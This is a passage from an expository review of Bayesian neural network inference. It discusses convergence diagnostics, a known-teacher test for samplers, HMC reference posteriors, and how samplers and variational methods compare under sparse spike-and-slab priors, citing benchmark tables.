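Farquhar instead proposes judging an approximation by the quality of the decisions it leads to, on problems that depend on a particular strength of Bayesian reasoning. One is learning from data that arrive in batches, since the exact posterior does not depend on the order in which the data arrive. Another is choosing which examples to label next, which requires knowing where the model is uncertain. Farquhar also shows that the standard benchmarks for both problems have flaws unrelated to the quality of the posterior, and concedes that good results on one problem do not guarantee good results on a similar one.

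For sparse networks, the same approximation can therefore be good enough for one purpose and useless for another. Someone who wants a small network for predictions can use a much less accurate posterior than a doctor who wants to know which of two correlated blood tests can be dropped.

### Several chains and effective sample size

The standard check on a sampler is to run several chains from different starting points and compare them. The statistic R-hat does this for one quantity at a time, such as the noise level. Let W be the average variance of the quantity within the chains and B the variance of the chains' means. Apart from small corrections,

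$$\hat R=\sqrt{\frac{W+B}{W}}$$

If four chains each have a standard deviation of 1, with two centred at 0 and two at 1, then B = 1/3 and R-hat is 1.15. A common rule requires R-hat to be at most 1.01, so the standard deviation of the chains' means can be at most about 14% of the standard deviation within a chain.

Successive draws from a chain are similar, so 1,000 of them contain less information than 1,000 independent draws. The effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would estimate a given quantity equally well. The simulation error of an estimated mean is the posterior standard deviation divided by the square root of the effective sample size. For an inclusion probability of one half, the simulation error is 0.025 with 400 effective draws and 0.1 with 25.

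Both statistics can look fine when all the chains have missed the same region. In the regression puzzle with two separate solutions of ten inputs, if each chain falls into one of the solutions at random and stays there, four chains have a one in eight chance of all ending up in the same solution. In that case, R-hat would be close to one, and every estimated inclusion probability would be badly wrong.

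Neural networks also cause the opposite problem: R-hat for the weights can be very large when nothing is wrong, because separate chains usually settle in different equivalent orderings of the hidden units. Researchers therefore usually compute it for quantities that do not depend on the ordering, such as the predictions. In *Position*, which argues for sampling in Bayesian deep learning, Sommer and Rügamer (2026) consider diagnostics on the weights uninformative and warn that diagnostics on the function can make chains look misleadingly alike. They regard a better test as an open problem.

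### A network with known weights

Piccioli and colleagues get round the danger that all the chains are wrong together by creating data for which one exact posterior draw is known. The method has four steps:

1. Draw the weights of a "teacher" network from the prior.
2. Use the teacher to generate noisy outputs for a set of inputs.
3. Start one chain at the teacher's weights and another at an ordinary starting point, and run both on the generated data.
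4. Follow some quantity, such as the test error, in both chains until the two curves merge.

The teacher's weights are an exact draw from the posterior because drawing weights from the prior and then data given those weights produces pairs with the same distribution as drawing the data first and then weights from the posterior. The first chain starts at the teacher's weights, so it starts with a draw from the posterior. The time until the second chain joins it is a lower bound on how long the sampler needs. This bound applies only to the quantity being measured, since some quantities settle much sooner than others.

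This test works only for artificial outputs, and a sampler that passes it may still fail on real data that no network of that size generated. But it would suit the spike-and-slab prior, because drawing a sparse teacher requires only biased coin flips and draws from the slab. We could track the number of inputs with any nonzero connection, so that a sampler that finds good predictions but the wrong inputs would fail the test.

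### HMC as a reference

For real data there is no teacher, and the usual substitute for the exact posterior is a very long run of HMC. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) used 512 TPU chips to run HMC on a 20-layer CIFAR-10 image classifier with a Gaussian prior. Each draw took 70,248 gradients over all 40,960 training images. The three chains together took as much computation as 60 million passes through the data in ordinary training.

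R-hat was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities. Most weights also had a low R-hat, but some had very large values, so the chains had clearly not mixed over the weights.

Izmailov and colleagues then measured how close methods that need less computation came to the HMC predictions. Agreement is the share of test images for which two methods give the same class the highest probability. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, averaged over images. For example, if one method gives two classes probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the total variation is 0.1. The table compares some of the methods with HMC, and its last column gives the accuracy on images with added noise, blur and similar damage. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two.

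| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation | Accuracy, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC, cyclical steps | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 | 76.4% |
| Stochastic-gradient Langevin sampling | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% |
| Ensemble of 50 trained networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% |
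| One trained network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% |

An ensemble of separately trained networks is not designed to sample the posterior, yet its predictions were closer to HMC's than those of mean-field variational inference. On corrupted images, HMC had the lowest accuracy of all the methods. If HMC is near the exact posterior, a method can therefore predict better on such images by being further from it.

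In *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the published HMC draws and questioned whether HMC had reached the posterior. All three chains predicted the same class for 90% of the ordinary test images, but for fewer than 60% under some corruptions. To see how much disagreement the limited number of draws would cause, they made imitation chains by resampling the draws of one chain. These agreed on more than 94% of images in every data set. The accuracy of the real chains differed by up to 8% on some corrupted images, and one chain did worse than the other two on every corruption.

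The HMC reference is therefore reasonably good for images like the training data and poor for unfamiliar ones, where people most want reliable uncertainty estimates. HMC also cannot provide a reference for the spike-and-slab prior.

### Samplers and variational inference under one sparse prior

The most direct evidence on sparse networks comes from the house-price experiments of Arnstad and colleagues. They ran two samplers and a variational method under the same spike-and-slab prior, with w = 0.3, which sets 70% of the weights to zero on average. The samplers were the sticky ZigZag and the sticky Boomerang, which moves the weights along ellipses around a Gaussian centred on a trained network. The variational method was Hubin and Storvik's, which approximates the posterior with independent weights.

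The table gives the typical test error in thousands of dollars, with standard errors over five random splits of the data. Coverage is the share of test prices inside the 90% prediction intervals. The smaller network has one hidden layer of 50 units and the larger has three.

| Parameters | Method | Weights at zero | Test error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 752 | Sticky ZigZag | 67% | 2.97 ± 0.23 | 92% |
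| 752 | Sticky Boomerang | 64% | 2.98 ± 0.18 | 89% |
| 752 | Variational | 86% | 3.27 ± 0.24 | 92% |
| 752 | Dense network, NUTS | none | 2.86 ± 0.22 | 91% |
| 5,852 | Sticky ZigZag | 69% | 2.90 ± 0.24 | 88% |
| 5,852 | Sticky Boomerang | 67% | 2.87 ± 0.20 | 81% |
| 5,852 | Variational | 88% | 3.62 ± 0.28 | 89% |
| 5,852 | Dense network, NUTS | none | 2.73 ± 0.20 | 89% |

On the smaller network, the variational method's error was 0.3 higher than the samplers', only slightly more than one standard error. The gap of about 0.7 on the larger network is harder to attribute to chance. The variational method also had a higher error than both sticky samplers on the three other data sets, with both network sizes. In predicting concrete strength, for example, the larger network's error was 6.42 ± 0.17 with the variational method and 4.76 ± 0.25 with the sticky ZigZag.

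The variational method's extra sparsity does not explain its higher error. With w = 0.1, the samplers set 85% to 89% of the weights to zero, about as many as the variational method with w = 0.3. At that sparsity, their error was 3.07 on the smaller network and 2.89 to 2.99 on the larger one, still well below the variational method's.

The difference in sparsity also matters because the two methods approximate the same posterior but give very different estimates of how many connections the data support. Of the 700 weights in the smaller network that can be zero, the ZigZag keeps about 230 on average, and the variational method keeps about 100. On the building energy data, with a network of 502 parameters, the ZigZag sets 50% of the weights to zero and the variational method 80%.

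A likely reason is how the mean-field objective treats weights that the data do not determine. Under the exact posterior, such a weight keeps its prior inclusion probability of 0.3, and other weights can compensate for its random value. A mean-field approximation treats the weights as independent, so the others cannot compensate and the random value only adds noise to the predictions. Switching the weight off removes this noise and increases the divergence from the prior by only −log 0.7, or about 0.36.

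The comparison does not separate the effect of the variational family from that of imperfect training. Arnstad and colleagues also tried tuning the noise level on held-out data and starting from random weights. For the larger network, this reduced the error on every data set, but it was still higher than the samplers' error. A better optimum within the same family might close more of the gap.

### Whether the samplers converged

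Arnstad and colleagues checked convergence on one of the five splits. They trained four networks from different random starts, began one chain from each trained network, and ran every ZigZag and Boomerang chain for ten million gradient evaluations. The table gives R-hat and the effective sample size for the logarithm of the noise level and for the test error, again with w = 0.3. The four chains together gave 16,000 draws for the sticky samplers and 4,000 for NUTS.

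| Parameters | Sampler | R-hat, noise | Effective draws, noise | R-hat, test error | Effective draws, test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 752 | Sticky ZigZag | 1.00 | 2,763 | 1.00 | 3,529 |
| 752 | Sticky Boomerang | 1.01 | 1,676 | 1.00 | 4,095 |
| 752 | Dense network, NUTS | 1.00 | 4,854 | 1.00 | 3,961 |
| 5,852 | Sticky ZigZag | 1.04 | 67 | 1.04 | 191 |
| 5,852 | Sticky Boomerang | 1.70 | 6 | 2.03 | 5 |
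| 5,852 | Dense network, NUTS | 1.00 | 1,624 | 1.00 | 3,478 |

On the smaller network, all the samplers in the table converged by these measures, although the sticky Boomerang with w = 0.1 had only 62 effective draws of the noise level. On the larger network, the ZigZag chains all reached the same noise level and test error, but they mixed so slowly that Arnstad and colleagues do not claim full convergence. On the dense posterior, NUTS produced about 20 times as many effective draws of the noise level per gradient evaluation as the dense ZigZag on the smaller network, and about 50 times as many on the larger one.

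The Boomerang chains on the larger network stayed near their starting points. Each trained network fitted the training data too closely, so the estimated noise was too low. This made the Gaussian at the centre of the sampler's ellipses too narrow, and the chains moved in small orbits around it. The sticky Boomerang still had the lowest test error of the three sparse methods on this network. The failure appeared in its coverage, which was 81% instead of 90%, and in the probability its predictions gave to the test prices.

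The runs used for the error comparison were a tenth as long as these chains. At the rates Arnstad and colleagues measured, a sticky ZigZag run of that length provides about two effective draws of the noise level and five of the test error on the larger network, and about 70 and 90 on the smaller one. Even so, the test error was already close to its final value after the shorter run, while the noise level was still drifting. This agrees with what Papamarkou and colleagues found for chains that do not converge. Starting the chains from trained networks, which already predict well, helps.

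The inclusion probabilities may not have settled even when the predictions have. Arnstad and colleagues check the convergence of the noise level and the test error, neither of which depends much on which of two interchangeable connections is in the network. With only five effective draws, the estimate of an inclusion probability of one half would have a simulation error of 0.22.

On the energy data with the larger network, two samplers of the same dense posterior gave clearly different errors: 0.27 ± 0.02 for NUTS and 0.35 ± 0.02 for the dense ZigZag. The sticky ZigZag, which samples the sparse posterior, had an error of 0.34. Arnstad and colleagues attribute the difference between the dense samplers to incomplete convergence, although they checked convergence only on the house price data. Comparing the sticky ZigZag with NUTS would suggest that the sparse prior predicts worse, but comparing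 it with the dense ZigZag would suggest that the prior makes no difference. Nobody knows how well the sparse posterior would predict if a sampler converged.

For the house-price networks, the share of zeros stayed close to 1 − w for values of w from 0.01 to 0.9, so the prior largely determined the sparsity. On the smaller network, the error fell as w rose and levelled off at about w = 0.5, so the sparse posterior predicted about as well as the dense one only when it was not very sparse.

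### Sampling larger networks

Sampling has become much faster for dense networks. Sommer and colleagues first train several networks in the ordinary way, then start a sampling chain from each one. The weights move at a constant speed, the gradient of the log posterior turns them towards more probable values, and small random turns help them reach new regions.

Sommer and colleagues use a sampler without an accept-or-reject step, which leaves a small bias. In HMC, which has that step, the numerical error grows with the number of weights, so the step size has to shrink to keep the acceptance rate up, and the chain slows down. Sommer and colleagues control the bias by tuning the step size until the numerical error per weight is small. They argue that the bias is then negligible compared with the errors from the starting point and the limited number of draws.

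Each chain computes 120,000 gradients, two for each of its 60,000 steps. NUTS often needed about 1.1 million for 1,000 draws. On a large protein data set, sampling took 20 minutes, compared with 153 for NUTS, and training the starting networks took 12 minutes. On a small yacht data set, sampling was no faster than NUTS.

The new sampler had a slightly better average log probability on new data than NUTS on all six regression data sets, for example −0.750 against −0.760 on the proteins. Both samplers target the same posterior, so a more accurate target cannot explain the better score. Only NUTS is asymptotically exact, so either its chains had not converged or the new sampler's bias happened to help.

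Sommer and Rügamer collect results for much larger networks. The table gives the average log probability of the correct answer on new data, except in the last row, which gives a score for telling unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance).

| Network | Weights sampled | Comparison method | Its score | Score with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, photographs | 11.2 million | Ensemble | −0.30 | −0.26 |
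| Vision transformer, photographs | 22 million | Ensemble | −0.99 | −0.77 |
| Wide convolutional network, photographs | 73 million | Averaged training weights | −0.56 | −0.31 |
| Llama 3 language model, fine-tuning | 218 million of 8 billion | Ordinary training | 0.80 | 0.95 |

The language model predicted English text slightly worse with sampling than with ordinary training (a loss of 4.40 against 4.20). The samplers in the table compute gradients on subsets of the data, so none is exact, and Sommer and Rügamer concede that nobody can guarantee convergence for such networks. They claim that sampling gives a better approximation than the alternatives for a similar amount of training computation. These results support that claim for predictions, but they do not measure the distance to the posterior.

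### What this means for sparse priors

Sommer and Rügamer defend simple Gaussian priors, partly because Bayesian networks that use them already perform very well. But the studies they collect compare sampling with other training methods, so we can't tell from them whether a sparse prior would have done better or worse. Sommer and colleagues use a standard Gaussian prior throughout and leave other priors to future work.

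Izmailov and colleagues compared priors on a network that classifies film reviews. Accuracy was 86.6% with a Gaussian, 86.3% with a mixture of two Gaussians and 86.9% with the heavier-tailed logistic distribution. They conclude that the network's architecture matters much more than the prior on its weights. But the narrow Gaussian in their mixture was half as wide as the broad one, which is far too wide to act as a spike. The result is therefore only weak evidence about the horseshoe, and it doesn't tell us how priors that allow weights to be exactly zero would perform.

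The fast samplers would not transfer easily to sparse priors either, because they rely on gradients and a point mass has none. Under the horseshoe, numerical errors would be largest near zero, where the gradient grows without bound, and a sampler without an accept-or-reject step cannot correct them.

Sparsity could be more useful after sampling. According to Sommer and Rügamer, prediction is the main practical bottleneck, because every stored draw has to process every new input. They estimate that prediction can take up to 1,000 times as long as with an ordinary network, even when several processors share the work. If 98% of the weights in each draw are zero, as in Arnstad and colleagues' fully connected digit network, 1,000 draws contain as many nonzero weights as 20 dense networks. Computing time would fall by less, because the zeros are scattered.

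### The limits of predictive scores

Most evidence on Bayesian neural networks consists of scores on new data, and a method can score well without approximating the posterior well. Sharma and colleagues treated only some of a network's weights as random and fitted the rest as single values, so their method did not aim at the full posterior. With mean-field variational inference on CIFAR-10, a network in which only the input layer was random reached 95.7% accuracy, compared with 94.7% when all the weights were random and 95.6% with ordinary training.

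Scores on familiar data also miss errors that matter later. In the earlier example with two identical inputs and a strong signal, the mean-field approximation selects the first input, while the exact posterior splits its probability between the two. If the instrument measuring the second input breaks and always reads zero, while the first input has the value 1, the exact posterior predicts an effect of 1.5 with a standard deviation of 1.5, because the broken input may be the one that matters. The mean-field approximation predicts 2.9 with a standard deviation of 0.8. No test on data from before the breakdown would have shown this difference.
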